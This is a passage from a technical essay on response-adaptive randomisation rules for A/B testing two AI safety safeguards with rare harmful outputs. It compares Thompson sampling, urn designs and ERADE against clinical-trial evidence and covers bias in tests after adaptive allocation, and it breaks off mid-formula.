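Clipping also helps a good safeguard recover from bad luck. Suppose the early record is reversed, with 1 harmful output in A's arm and 3 in B's. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior then gives B 19% of traffic. As A handles more conversations, the developer will learn that A's true rate is 2 per 10,000, but B's record will still look worse than that. Even if the developer knew A's rate exactly, B would get only 14% of traffic until it had handled enough conversations to improve its record. With a floor of 30%, B would handle those conversations about twice as fast.

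Once B's share reaches the 70% limit, the test is the same as a fixed 70% split, so a clipped rule can't prevent more harm than a split that gives B 70% from the start. The clipped rule's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know beforehand which safeguard should get the 70%.

### Urn rules

Urn rules adjust the shares without estimating any probabilities. They descend from Zelen's play-the-winner rule, which stays with one arm until it produces a harmful output and then switches to the other. In the running example, that rule would stay with A for 5,000 conversations on average and with B for 10,000, so B would get two-thirds of the traffic. The arms' counts of harmful outputs would differ by at most one, so the evidence for B would be that it handled more conversations per harmful output.

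This rule works surprisingly well for rare harm, but the developer has to label every output immediately to know when to switch, and the assignment isn't random. At 100,000 conversations a day, a run of conversations assigned to A lasts about 72 minutes, so an attack then would affect only A's record.

Wei and Durham introduced a random version in 1978, which they called the randomised play-the-winner rule. It works as follows:

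1. Put at least one ball for each safeguard into an urn.
2. For each conversation, draw a ball at random, use the safeguard it stands for, and return it.
3. If the output is harmless, add a ball for the same safeguard. If it is harmful, add a ball for the other one.

In the long run, B's share should approach

$$\frac{h_A}{h_A+h_B},$$

or two-thirds in the running example, as under Zelen's rule. But according to *Response-adaptive randomization*, the usual formula for how much the share varies gives an infinite answer when the two failure rates add up to 50% or less. In the running example they add up to 0.03%.

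Harmless outputs add nearly all the balls. Each one adds a ball for the safeguard just used, even if the other is better. As long as every output is harmless, an urn that starts with one ball of each kind produces the same shares as Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, so B's share soon settles near a random value. Harmful outputs hardly affect it afterwards because they add only about 70 balls in 470,000 conversations.

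*Response-adaptive randomization* shows that when failures are this rare, the share's distance from its long-run value shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(h_A+h_B)}$, where $n$ is the number of conversations. With an exponent of $-0.0003$, more than 99% of an early deviation remains after 470,000 conversations. Halving the deviation would require multiplying the traffic by a number with about a thousand digits.

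According to *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials*, the exact distribution of the long-run variation is unknown when the failure rates add up to less than 50%. For harm this rare, however, the distribution of each safeguard's share after any realistic amount of traffic must be close to that of an urn with no failures, which is uniform between 0 and 100%. B's average share after 470,000 conversations is 50.06%. About one time in five, one safeguard gets more than 90% of the traffic, and it is almost as likely to be A as B. The developer loses statistical power without reducing harm on average.

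Starting with more balls doesn't solve the problem. If the urn begins with 10,000 of each kind, B's share stays within about a percentage point of 50% throughout the test, because harmful outputs are too few to move it further. An equal burn-in has the same effect. After the record of 3 against 1, an urn that started with one ball of each kind would contain 9,999 balls for A and 10,003 for B, giving B a share of 50.01%.

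The rule has also caused problems in medicine. In a 1985 trial of newborns with respiratory failure, it assigned 11 of the 12 infants to the same treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization* attributes this mainly to the small sample, the rule's high variability and its dependence on the balls in the urn at the start.

Ivanova's drop-the-loser rule of 2003 removes the main source of randomness. The developer returns each drawn ball to the urn unless the resulting output is harmful. The urn also contains a special ball that keeps it from running out. When the developer draws the special ball, they assign no conversation and return it with one new ball for each safeguard. B's long-run share is again two-thirds, but it varies much less.

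When harm is rare, the urn takes far too long to reach its long-run balance of about 5,000 balls for A and 10,000 for B. If it started with one ball for each mitigation and a single special ball, it would hold only about 1,300 balls after 470,000 conversations, and B's share would be about 51%. After 65 million conversations, B's share would still be only 59%.

In *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs*, Hu, Zhang and He (2009) saw a mild version of this delay in simulated trials of 100 patients. With success rates of 90% and 70%, the better treatment's long-run share of patients is 75%. Drop-the-loser assigned it 64% of patients on average, and their own rule assigned it 72%.

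### Steering towards a target share

With a target-tracking rule, the developer first chooses a formula for the ideal share, such as the Neyman or Rosenberger target, and then a rule for steering the actual share towards it. An urn combines these two decisions. Separating them lets the developer use the same long-run share as the urn rules, $h_A/(h_A+h_B)$, without waiting for an urn to fill.

The formula uses estimates of both rates. To avoid estimates of zero, Hu and colleagues add half an event to the count and one to the number of patients in each arm. With 3 harmful outputs for A and 1 for B, the estimated rates are 3.5 and 1.5 per 10,001 conversations, so the target for B is $3.5/5$, or 70%. B has received 50% of the traffic so far, so it must receive more than 70% of the next conversations to reach that target.

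#### The doubly adaptive biased coin

The doubly adaptive biased coin, which Hu and Zhang developed in 2004 from earlier work by Eisele, bases the next share on both the target and the share so far. If the estimated target for B is $\rho$ and B's share so far is $x$, the next conversation goes to B with probability

$$\frac{\rho\left(\dfrac{\rho}{x}\right)^{\gamma}}{\rho\left(\dfrac{\rho}{x}\right)^{\gamma}+(1-\rho)\left(\dfrac{1-\rho}{1-x}\right)^{\gamma}}.$$

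The constant $\gamma$ sets how hard the rule pushes towards the target. With $\gamma=0$, the next share equals the target, whatever has happened so far. With $\gamma=2$, the example gives

$$\frac{0.7\times1.4^2}{0.7\times1.4^2+0.3\times0.6^2}=\frac{1.372}{1.480},$$

or 93%. As B's actual share approaches 70%, so does the probability.

#### The efficient design

Hu and colleagues' rule, which they call ERADE (efficient randomised-adaptive design), uses a simple jump instead. The next conversation goes to B with probability

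$$\begin{cases}\alpha\rho & \text{if } x>\rho,\\ \rho & \text{if } x=\rho,\\ 1-\alpha(1-\rho) & \text{if } x<\rho,\end{cases}$$

where they consider it reasonable to set $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.7. With $\alpha=1/2$, B is below its target in the example and gets $1-0.5\times0.3$, or 85%, of the next conversations. If the estimated target doesn't change, B's overall share reaches 70% after about another 27,000 conversations. Once it goes above 70%, B's probability drops to 35% until it falls back.

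The developer shouldn't use either of these shares for a large batch. If B got 93% of the next 100,000 conversations, its overall share would rise to about 86%, far above the target. The number of conversations in each arm is available immediately, even when the labels take days, so the software can adjust the assignment probability after every conversation and update the target only when new labels arrive.

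#### Which rule to use

Hu and Rosenberger showed that, for a given target, the final test has more power when the allocation varies less around that target. ERADE has the least variation possible in large samples, while the biased coin only approaches that minimum as $\gamma$ grows. But when harm is rare, most of the variation comes from estimating the target, which no allocation rule can avoid. After 470,000 conversations in the running example, large-sample formulas give B's share a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points under ERADE and 6.2 under the biased coin with $\gamma=2$. After only 20,000 conversations, the ERADE figure would be 27 points. The formula is unreliable with so few harmful outputs, but a figure this large shows that early estimates of the target are very imprecise.

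ERADE is more precise, but its assignments are easier to predict. For a long-run share of two-thirds and $\alpha=1/2$, someone who knew the current probabilities could guess the next assignment correctly 78% of the time, compared with 67% under the biased coin. In medicine, a doctor who can guess the next assignment might choose which patient to enrol accordingly. Predictability matters less for safeguards, because software assigns conversations as they arrive and nobody chooses which comes next. *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a family of rules that, for large trials, has both the least variation and the least predictability.

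A more practical reason to prefer ERADE is that it keeps the arms balanced before any harm occurs. During that period, the added half events make the estimated target for B almost equal to the share of traffic B has already had. The biased coin then corrects only weakly towards 50%, so B's share can drift as it does with an urn. ERADE always sends less than half of the new traffic to the larger arm. An equal burn-in prevents most of the biased coin's drift.

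Delayed labels can also matter more in a short test than large-sample theory suggests. *Response-adaptive randomization* shows that delays don't change the long-run behaviour of many of these rules, as long as very long delays are rare enough. But it measures a delay by how many patients arrive during it. At 100,000 conversations a day, a three-day delay means 300,000 arrivals, so a test of 470,000 conversations would be more than half over before the first label could affect the target.

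#### Tracking harm and refusals together

A developer may also want needless refusals to affect the traffic shares. *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints* (Mukherjee, 2026) extends ERADE to outcomes ranked by importance. The method compares pairs of patients, one from each arm, on the most important outcome and moves to the next only if they tie. The target allocation depends on how much more often one treatment wins than the other.

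This ranking works poorly when the most important outcome is rare. In the running example, 99.97% of pairs tie on harm, so the comparison nearly always moves on to refusals. The needless-refusal rates used earlier were 5 in 10,000 for A and 10 in 10,000 for B. At those rates, B wins more pairs than A on harm, by 1 in 10,000, but loses more on refusals, by 5 in 10,000. The method would therefore favour A, even though A lets through twice as much harm and harm comes first in the ranking. Mukherjee's example formula gives B a target of 49.98%, only just below half, because almost all pairs tie on refusals too. It makes more sense to base the shares on harm alone and keep the separate ceiling for needless refusals.

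### Rules for a quick verdict

Top-two Thompson sampling, Russo's modification of Thompson sampling, is meant to identify the best option with as few measurements as possible. The rule first picks an option by ordinary Thompson sampling and measures it with probability $\beta$. Otherwise it repeats the draw until it gets a different option, and measures that one. This prevents the rule from measuring the current favourite almost every time.

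With only two safeguards, the different option can only be the other safeguard. If $P$ is the probability that B is better, Russo's formula reduces to a share for B of

$$\beta P+(1-\beta)(1-P).$$

At his default setting of $\beta=1/2$, B's share is always 50%, whatever the record. With $\beta=0.7$, B's share in the example is 62.5% and always stays between 30% and 70%. At that setting, top-two sampling is a smoother alternative to clipping because the share approaches the limit gradually as the evidence grows, instead of reaching it after four harmful outputs.

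Russo's rules needed fewer than half as many measurements as an equal split in his test with five options, because they measured clearly bad options less and the two that were hardest to tell apart more. Two safeguards offer no such reduction, since the comparison always needs both. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any outcomes with fixed bounds and shows that the rule can use the option with the best record as its leader. These results don't change the calculation for two options.

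*On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (Wang, Ariu and Proutiere, 2023) also proves that no adaptive rule can reliably improve on an equal split when there are two arms, yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed number of measurements. The paper compares rules by how quickly the chance of choosing the wrong arm shrinks as the number of measurements grows. By this measure, any rule that beats an equal split for some pair of rates does worse than an equal split for another pair.

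A fixed split chosen for the true rates can do slightly better, but the developer doesn't know those rates. In the running example, the best fixed split by this measure is about 53% for A and 47% for B, which matches the result of Azriel and colleagues' formula. It would shorten the test by only about 0.3%. The theorem covers the risk of a wrong choice in large samples, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from an uneven split for a developer who wants to reduce harm.

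Successive elimination also splits traffic equally among the remaining options. After each round, it calculates a margin of error for each option and drops any whose margin no longer overlaps with the leader's. With two safeguards, dropping one ends the test, so the method is an equal split with a stopping rule, and any saving comes from stopping early. The developer needs stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checks.

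The margins need care when harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality is commonly used because it holds for any outcome between 0 and 1. But its margins are wide enough to cover an event that happens half the time, which has more than 1,600 times the variance of the harm in the running example. Even with a single check and a margin for the difference itself, separating rates of 2 and 1 per 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 370 million conversations in each arm. *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) finds that general-purpose bounds are least efficient when both rates are close to 0 or 1. It also finds a "strong incentive to use uniform sampling" when two arms have yes-or-no outcomes. A developer who uses elimination should therefore base the margins on the Poisson or binomial distribution, which account for how rare the harm is.

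### The rules side by side

The table shows the result of applying each rule after 10,000 conversations in each arm, with 3 harmful outputs in one arm and 1 in the other. The Thompson rows use a uniform prior, and the long-run shares assume that harmful-output rates stay constant.

| Rule | Aim | B's next share | B's long-run share | Main weakness with rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Least harm during the test | 81% | Almost 100% | Overreacts to the first few harmful outputs, then learns little about A |
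| Thompson sampling, exponent 1/2 | Less harm with a gentler tilt | 68% | Almost 100% | Still depends heavily on the prior when the arms are unequal |
| Thompson sampling, clipped at 30% and 70% | Less harm with a minimum sample from each arm | 70% | 70% | Can reach its limit on very weak evidence |
| Randomised play-the-winner | More traffic for the better safeguard | 50.01% | 67% in theory | Settles near a random share, or stays at 50% after a burn-in |
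| Drop-the-loser | More traffic for the better safeguard | About 50% | 67% | Takes tens of millions of conversations to move |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin, $\gamma=2$ | A chosen target share | 93%, falling towards 70% | 67% | Follows a target based on very few harmful outputs |
| ERADE, $\alpha=1/2$ | A chosen target share with the least variation | 85%, until B's overall share reaches 70% | 67% | Follows a target based on very few harmful outputs |
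| Top-two Thompson sampling, $\beta=1/2$ | Fastest correct choice | 50% | 50% | Reduces harm only if the test stops early |
| Successive elimination | Fastest correct choice | 50% | 50% until the test stops | Runs far too long with general-purpose margins |

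## What simulations and clinical trials show

In published simulations, adaptive rules generally keep their statistical power only if they move few patients to the better treatment. Statisticians still disagree about whether adaptive rules are worth using, partly because they test different rules and count failures in different ways.

### How far each rule tilts

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments that succeed in 25% and 35% of patients, running each allocation rule 10,000 times. They set the trial size at 654 patients so that an equal split would have 80% power. For each rule, they counted successes and how often the worse treatment received more patients than the better one by a margin of more than 10% of the trial's total.

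The table shows their results for 654 patients. They don't give power figures beside these results, so the last column gives a rough substitute, the power of a fixed split with the same average share.

| Rule | Average share to the better treatment | Successes | Large imbalance towards the worse treatment | Power of a fixed split at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split by coin toss | 50% | 196 | 0.5% | 80% |
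| ERADE | 54% | 199 | 0.0% | 80% |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 54% | 199 | 0.0% | 80% |
| Thompson sampling, growing exponent | 71% | 210 | 1.0% | 74% |
| Thompson sampling, exponent 1/2 | 79% | 215 | 1.1% | 65% |
| Thompson sampling | 85% | 220 | 4.2% | 54% |

Giving every patient the better treatment would produce 229 successes, so Thompson sampling achieves 24 of the 33 possible extra successes. But it loses about a third of the power. The real loss is probably larger, because the share of patients on each treatment varies from run to run, and very uneven runs lose more power than fairly even ones gain. ERADE and the biased coin, which here aimed for the Rosenberger target, lose almost no power but add only 3 successes.

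With 200 patients, Thompson sampling has a 13.7% chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment, compared with 6.9% for coin tossing. These probabilities understate Thompson sampling's disadvantage, because its bad runs are much worse. In the worst 2.5% of runs, at least 191 of the 200 patients get the worse treatment under Thompson sampling, compared with at least 114 under coin tossing. Assigning patients in balanced blocks also easily removes the imbalances that coin tossing produces.

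The risk of assigning many more patients to the worse treatment falls quickly as the difference between the treatments grows. When the better treatment succeeds in more than about 40% of patients, all the adaptive rules that Robertson and colleagues plotted carry less of this risk than coin tossing does.

### The case against adaptive rules

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of up to 200 patients. Each trial stopped early if one treatment had more than a 99% probability of being better. When the treatments' success rates were 25% and 45%, an equal split had 86% power and Thompson sampling had 59%. An exponent of 1/2 raised Thompson sampling's power to 80%, and an exponent that grew during the trial raised it to 84%.

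Based on their average trial sizes and imbalances, the equal split gave the worse treatment to an average of 41 patients, Thompson sampling to 24, and the version with an exponent of 1/2 to 28. Compared with the equal split, that last version spared 13 patients the worse treatment but had 6 percentage points less power, a tradeoff some developers would accept.

More seriously, all of these designs involved checking the result after every patient, which led to a declared difference in 18% to 25% of trials when the treatments were equally good. Thall and colleagues preferred an equal split with only four checks and a stricter criterion. It also had 86% power, with a false-positive rate of 5%, although 65 patients received the worse treatment. Most of this improvement comes from the stopping rule. The equal split with continuous checking overestimated the 20-point difference by about 10 points,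 as much as the adaptive designs, while the design with four checks overestimated it by 3.

In Thall and colleagues' results, Thompson sampling has a 13.8% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one when the success rates are 25% and 35%. Splitting the first 20 patients equally between the treatments lowers this chance to 8.4% with almost no effect on power. Critics often cite a 43% chance, but that figure is for the case where both treatments succeed in 25% of patients, so neither is worse and the imbalance harms nobody.

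Korn and Freidlin (2010) started the modern debate with *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*. They compared fixed splits with a version of Thompson sampling that had a growing exponent and capped either share at 80%, in trials that didn't stop early. They concluded that adaptive randomisation is worse than an equal split for gaining information and offers patients in the trial "modest to no benefit".

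One of their comparisons shows how much this verdict depends on how failures are counted. With response rates of 20% and 40%, about 93 patients didn't respond under the adaptive design, compared with 92.4 under the equal split. These figures imply that the equal split needed 132 patients, while the adaptive trial had 140. But only about 47 patients in the adaptive trial got the worse treatment, compared with 66 under the equal split, so the better treatment would have prevented about 9 failures in the adaptive trial and 13 under the equal split.

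### What the replies establish

Robertson and colleagues object that these critics drew conclusions about adaptive randomisation in general after testing only Thompson sampling and its tempered versions. They cite simulations from 2004 in which the doubly adaptive biased coin was "as powerful or slightly more powerful" than an equal split and always had fewer failures. They also cite power gains of 2 to 4 percentage points, but those came from trials with three treatments, so a developer with two safeguards can't expect them.

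The objection is fair, but the available gain is small. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, calculated the most that any adaptive rule can reduce total failures without losing power. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the failure rates. Compared with an equal split, the largest possible reduction is

$$1-\frac{\left(q_1\sqrt{p_1}+q_2\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2}{(p_1q_1+p_2q_2)(q_1+q_2)}.$$

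For success rates of 20% and 40%, the largest possible reduction in total failures is about 3%, assuming a Wald test and a trial that doesn't stop early. The percentage reduction could be larger among the failures that the better treatment would have prevented.

Zhu and colleagues reported much larger savings. In their simulations, with every design set to 80% power, the biased coin reduced average failures from 159 to 150, or almost 6%, when the success rates were 20% and 35%. Yuan and Yin's formula allows a reduction of less than 2%. In their two other settings, failures fell by nearly 8%, where the formula allows 3% and 1.4%. Simulation error may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is a higher false-positive rate in the adaptive trials, which would make their power look better than it was. Zhu and colleagues don't report that rate. In an afterword to their letter, Sofía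 Villar criticises Korn and Freidlin for the same omission.

Villar also points out that Korn and Freidlin assumed the standard treatment could never be better than the new one. This assumption favours a fixed unequal split, which, unlike an adaptive rule, can't correct a wrong guess about which arm is better.

### How long to keep the split equal

Tang and colleagues studied how a burn-in changes Thompson sampling's performance. They calculated exact probabilities for trials of 60 and 240 patients, so their results have no simulation error.

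Without a burn-in, the false-positive rate of a test meant to keep it at 5% reached 14.5% with 60 patients and 13.3% with 240. The worst results for 60 patients came when both treatments succeeded more than 90% of the time. Safeguards may have the same problem because they nearly always succeed. The false-positive rate rises because a uniform prior lets the allocation drift early, which can leave one arm too small for a reliable comparison.

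In the trial of 240 patients, splitting the first tenth equally between the arms lowered the maximum false-positive rate to 9.0%, and splitting the first half equally lowered it to 6.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest the longer burn-in, with a quarter of the trial's patients in each arm, as a rule of thumb when strict control of false positives isn't essential. For trials that need strict control, they recommend an exact test that accounts for the allocation rule.

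A longer burn-in doesn't always increase power. With 240 patients and one of the exact tests, average power peaked at a burn-in of about 100 patients per arm, so adapting the shares for the last 40 patients didn't reduce average power. A very short burn-in can give a higher average share of patients the better treatment than none, because it makes an early mistake less likely.

In the running example, a burn-in lasting half of the 470,000-conversation test would split 235,000 conversations equally and lead to about 12 extra harmful outputs. The total would stay at about 12 if all the remaining traffic went to B, but would be at least 19 if B's share were limited to 70%. An equal split throughout would lead to 23.5, so the suggested burn-in gives up at least half of the possible reduction in extra harm.

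### What happened in real trials

Tang and colleagues mention a public list of only 30 response-adaptive trials from the last hundred years, 10 of them confirmatory. Three real trials show problems that simulations can miss.

#### Newborns with respiratory failure

In a 1985 trial, 11 of 12 infants received extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 11 survived, and the one infant who received conventional treatment died.

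The result persuaded few people because it contained almost no information about conventional treatment. Only one infant received it, and that infant's death is compatible with any true death rate above 2.5%, by the usual 95% interval. The survival of all 11 infants on ECMO is compatible with a death rate of up to 28%. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 infants was going to die, the chance that it would be the infant on conventional treatment was one in twelve. This calculation treats the group sizes as fixed, which they weren't. That infant may also have been sicker than the others.

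A developer could easily get a result like this. For example, A might let through one harmful output in 500 conversations while B lets through none in 5,500. If the safeguards were equally good and there was one harmful output in total, the chance that it came from A would also be one in twelve. The developer would know very little about A, even though B's record may look impressive.

James Ware reported a second ECMO trial in 1989. Robertson and colleagues describe its randomisation as fixed, but *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* describes it as adaptive. According to that paper, Ware accepted weaker evidence because he was concerned about continuing to randomise infants once one treatment looked clearly better. Both descriptions could be right if the trial started with fixed shares and changed them later.

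Robertson and colleagues say that trials made little use of adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years, largely because of this controversy. One exception, a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but added a burn-in to ensure enough patients received the control treatment. The ECMO trial is strong evidence against using an urn without a minimum number of patients in each arm, but much weaker evidence against adaptive rules in general.

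#### Patients with sarcoma

Thall and colleagues describe a trial of two chemotherapy regimens for soft tissue sarcoma. The allocation rule set different shares for four groups of patients, defined by tumour type and whether they'd had pelvic radiotherapy. Staff entered these details and the outcomes on a website, and made many mistakes. In one group, the rule gave the two-drug combination a 96% share, but would have given it 52% with the correct data. In another, it gave the combination 66% instead of 97%.

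The combination was better in all four groups, so the mistaken shares still favoured the right treatment. Thall and colleagues call this "sheer luck". By the end, 73 patients had received the combination and 49 the single drug, with 39 treatment failures in each arm. At those failure rates, an equal split of the same 122 patients would have had about 3 more failures.

Thall and colleagues recommend that a second person check any data the rule uses. For safeguards, this is another reason to have people check the grader's flags before the software updates the traffic shares.

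#### Patients with cardiac arrest

The ARREST trial, published in 2020, tested ECMO again, in adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and hadn't responded to treatment. The researchers planned to enrol up to 150 patients in groups of 30. After each group, they would adjust the share of patients assigned to each treatment, keeping it between 25% and 75%. They would stop the trial if the probability that one treatment was better rose above 98.6%. They expected 12% of patients to survive with standard care and 37% with ECMO.

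After the first 30 patients, the probability that ECMO was better was 98.61%, and the trial stopped. Those 30 patients were split equally, so the adaptive rule never changed anyone's treatment, and all the benefit to later patients came from stopping early.

Tang and colleagues found that the trial's stopping threshold, which the researchers set using a survival rate of 12%, let the false-positive rate reach 5% or more at some survival rates between 2% and 22%. A developer who sets a threshold by simulation should therefore try a range of harmful-output rates, including some well above and below A's past rate.

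### From common outcomes to rare harm

Treatments fail far more often than safeguards. The 654-patient trial had about 458 failures under an equal split, while a 470,000-conversation test of A and B would have about 70. Even in Pin and colleagues' CALISTO simulations, the lower failure rate was 0.9%, 45 times A's rate of harmful outputs.

The medical results can still give a rough idea of what to expect. Once each arm has enough failures, a rule's behaviour depends mainly on the size of the true difference relative to the random error. The 654-patient trial and the 470,000-conversation test both have about 80% power with an equal split, so Thompson sampling should behave similarly in both. If it gave B an average of 85% of the traffic, extra harmful outputs would fall from 23.5 to about 7, and power would fall from 80% to about 60%. In the worst 2.5% of tests, B would get less than a quarter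 of the traffic, resulting in at least 36 extra harmful outputs.

This estimate is least reliable for the start of the test. The medical trial has about 46 failures and 20 successes to learn from after the first tenth of its patients, while the developer has about 7 harmful outputs after the first tenth of the conversations. Chance and the prior therefore affect the developer's traffic shares much more. The simulations also leave out labelling delays.

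The rules that kept their power in the medical simulations would reduce harm even less when used to compare safeguards. At harmful-output rates of 2 and 1 per 10,000, Yuan and Yin's formula puts the reduction in total failures at less than one part in a billion, because the Rosenberger target is almost exactly an equal split when harm is this rare. A developer who wants unequal allocation to reduce harm noticeably has to choose a rule that moves more traffic, such as clipped Thompson sampling or the target that Pin and colleagues derived for the score test, and accept some loss of power or a longer test.

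Before choosing an allocation method, the developer can simulate the planned test using its own rates of harmful outputs. This takes little computing, because the software can draw the number of harmful outputs in each batch directly instead of simulating every conversation. The simulation should include the real labelling delay, the grader's errors and the planned limits on each safeguard's share of traffic. It should also cover cases in which the safeguards are equally good and in which B is worse. The developer should look at the average number of extra harmful outputs and also at the worst few per cent of runs, since the real test will happen only once.

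## Testing the difference after an adaptive split

When early results have influenced how later traffic is split, the ordinary estimates of A's and B's harmful-output rates are biased, and the ordinary test can produce too many false positives. Both errors are small if the developer keeps each mitigation's share of traffic above a minimum and rarely updates the shares. Several methods address these errors, but they usually reduce statistical power.

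### Why an unlucky safeguard looks worse than it is

Suppose two safeguards each let harm through in half of all conversations. Each handles one conversation, and a third goes to whichever produced less harm, with a coin toss to break ties. The first two conversations can turn out in four equally likely ways:

| First two outcomes | Third conversation | A's measured rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
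| A harmless, B harmful | Goes to A | 0.25 |
| A harmful, B harmless | Goes to B | 1 |
| Both harmless | Coin toss | 0.125 |
| Both harmful | Coin toss | 0.875 |

The last column averages 0.5625, although A's true rate is 0.5. B's measured rate is too high by the same amount. A gets a second conversation if it starts well and B doesn't, which tends to pull its measured rate back up towards one half. If A starts badly and B doesn't, A gets no second conversation, so its measured rate stays too high.

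The size of the bias follows from a simple argument. Let $h$ be an arm's true harmful-output rate, $\hat h$ its measured rate and $N$ the number of conversations it handles. The rule assigns each conversation before anyone knows the outcome, so the expected number of harmful outputs is $h\,E[N]$. That number is also $E[\hat h N]$, which gives

$$E[\hat h]-h=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat h,N)}{E[N]}.$$

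An adaptive rule sends less traffic to an arm with a high measured rate, so the covariance is negative and the measured rate is too high on average. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) find the opposite bias for outcomes where more is better. They simulated two equally good arms, splitting the first half of the traffic equally and then giving the leading arm 90% of the rest. The measured averages were too low, even with a million observations.

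A cautious adaptive split biases the measured rates very little. Suppose safeguards A and B both let through 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. The developer splits 235,000 conversations equally, then gives 70% of the next 235,000 to the safeguard that let through fewer harmful outputs. Each safeguard's measured rate averages about 2.02 per 10,000, so the bias is about 0.02, while the random error is about 0.3.

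Dropping an arm early makes the bias much larger. Suppose the equal split covers only 10,000 conversations per arm, and the arm with fewer harmful outputs then handles the other 450,000. The measured rate of harmful outputs averages 2.77 per 10,000 for the dropped safeguard and 1.98 for the one kept, so the dropped one looks about 40% more harmful even though the two are equally good.

### Why the ordinary test can fail

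The ordinary test divides the measured difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal curve. Gu and Lee (2010), in *A simulation study for comparing testing statistics in response-adaptive randomization*, note that many large-sample results for ordinary tests still apply if the allocation shares settle at a suitable target. ERADE's shares eventually do, but Thompson sampling's don't when the safeguards are equally good. In that case, after a first batch split equally, the probability that B is better is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, however large the batch is.

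Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that the test statistic isn't normal when the arms are equally good, however much data each batch contains. This happens with as few as two batches, and clipping the shares doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes exactly equal arms, but in their simulations confidence intervals were also unreliable when the difference was small compared with the noise.

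The statistic is no longer normally distributed because a large difference in the first batch gets too much weight. If the developer splits both batches equally, the first-batch difference accounts for half of the final statistic's variance. If the first batch favours B so strongly that B gets the whole second batch, the first-batch difference accounts for two-thirds, because A gets no new data to correct its first-batch result.

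With two batches, an adaptive split has little effect on the false-positive rate. By a normal approximation, the rate rises from 5% to about 5.5% with unclipped Thompson sampling and stays at about 5.0% with clipping at 30% and 70%. Tang and colleagues found much higher rates in trials that updated the shares after every patient and had no burn-in.

Most other rules cause less trouble if success rates stay constant. *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) simulated trials of 100 patients under several rules. Only Thompson sampling raised the false-positive rate, and only somewhat, even though the simulated version adapted slowly at first.

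### Weighting by the allocation share

To compare the remedies, suppose the running example produced the record below over two batches of 100,000 conversations. Traffic is split equally in the first batch, and B gets the clipped share of 70% in the second. Each count is the expected value under the true rates.

| | Conversations on A | Harmful outputs from A | Conversations on B | Harmful outputs from B |
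|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 50,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Second batch | 30,000 | 6 | 70,000 | 7 |

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias by counting each harmful output more heavily if its arm had little traffic at the time. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ ends in a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i$ be A's allocation share when that conversation arrived. A's estimated rate is

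$$\hat h_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\text{ in A}}\frac{Y_i}{e_i},$$

where $n$ counts the conversations in both arms. A's 10 harmful outputs in the first batch count twice each, and its 6 in the second count 3.3 times each. The total is 40 in 200,000, or 2 per 10,000, which is the true rate. The estimate is right on average for any rule that keeps every share above zero, because the divisor $n$ doesn't depend on the outcomes.

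The weights can make the estimate much less precise. If the developer hadn't clipped the shares, B would have had 90% of the second batch, and A would have produced about 2 harmful outputs in 10,000 conversations. Each of those would count ten times, so one more would raise A's estimated rate from 2 to 2.5 per 10,000. The weighted estimate's standard error would be 0.77 per 10,000, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary estimate, so matching the ordinary estimate's precision would take 1.8 times as much traffic. The weighted estimate also can't be relied on to be normally distributed, because its precision depends on chance variation in A's early results.

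Hadad and colleagues stabilise the weights to fix this. In the simplest version, which they credit to Luedtke and van der Laan, each harmful output counts $1/\sqrt{e_i}$ times instead of $1/e_i$:

$$\hat h_A=\frac{\sum_{i\text{ in A}}Y_i/\sqrt{e_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{e_i}}.$$

Every conversation then adds the same amount to the variance of the numerator, whatever the share was. For rare harm, the variance of the estimate is about

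$$V_A=\frac{\sum_{i\text{ in A}}Y_i/e_i}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{e_i}\right)^2}.$$

The developer does the same for B, using B's shares, and compares $(\hat h_A-\hat h_B)/\sqrt{V_A+V_B}$ with a normal curve. With B at 90% in the second batch, A's standard error falls from 0.77 to 0.62, so matching the ordinary estimate's precision takes only about 15% more traffic.

Hadad and colleagues' proof assumes that harm rates stay constant, that the developer fixes the length of the test beforehand, and that no share falls towards zero too quickly. Clipping satisfies the last condition. The stabilised estimate can still be slightly biased in a short test.

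Their simulations also suggest that the normal curve is accurate even when the worst of three arms has only about 50 observations. This result doesn't apply to safeguards, because every simulated observation was a measurement on a continuous scale, whereas harmful outputs are so rare that 50 conversations on A contain only 0.01 on average.

### Testing batch by batch

Zhang and colleagues keep the batches separate. The developer sets the shares before a batch begins, so within that batch the comparison is an ordinary randomised experiment. For batch $t$, let $n_{A,t}$ and $n_{B,t}$ be the numbers of conversations in the two arms, $n_t$ their sum, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of a single outcome. For rare harm, this variance is about the same as the overall harmful-output rate in the batch. The test calculates

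$$Z_t=\sqrt{\frac{n_{A,t}\,n_{B,t}}{n_t\,\sigma_t^2}}\;\left(\hat h_{A,t}-\hat h_{B,t}\right)$$

for each of the $T$ batches and combines them as

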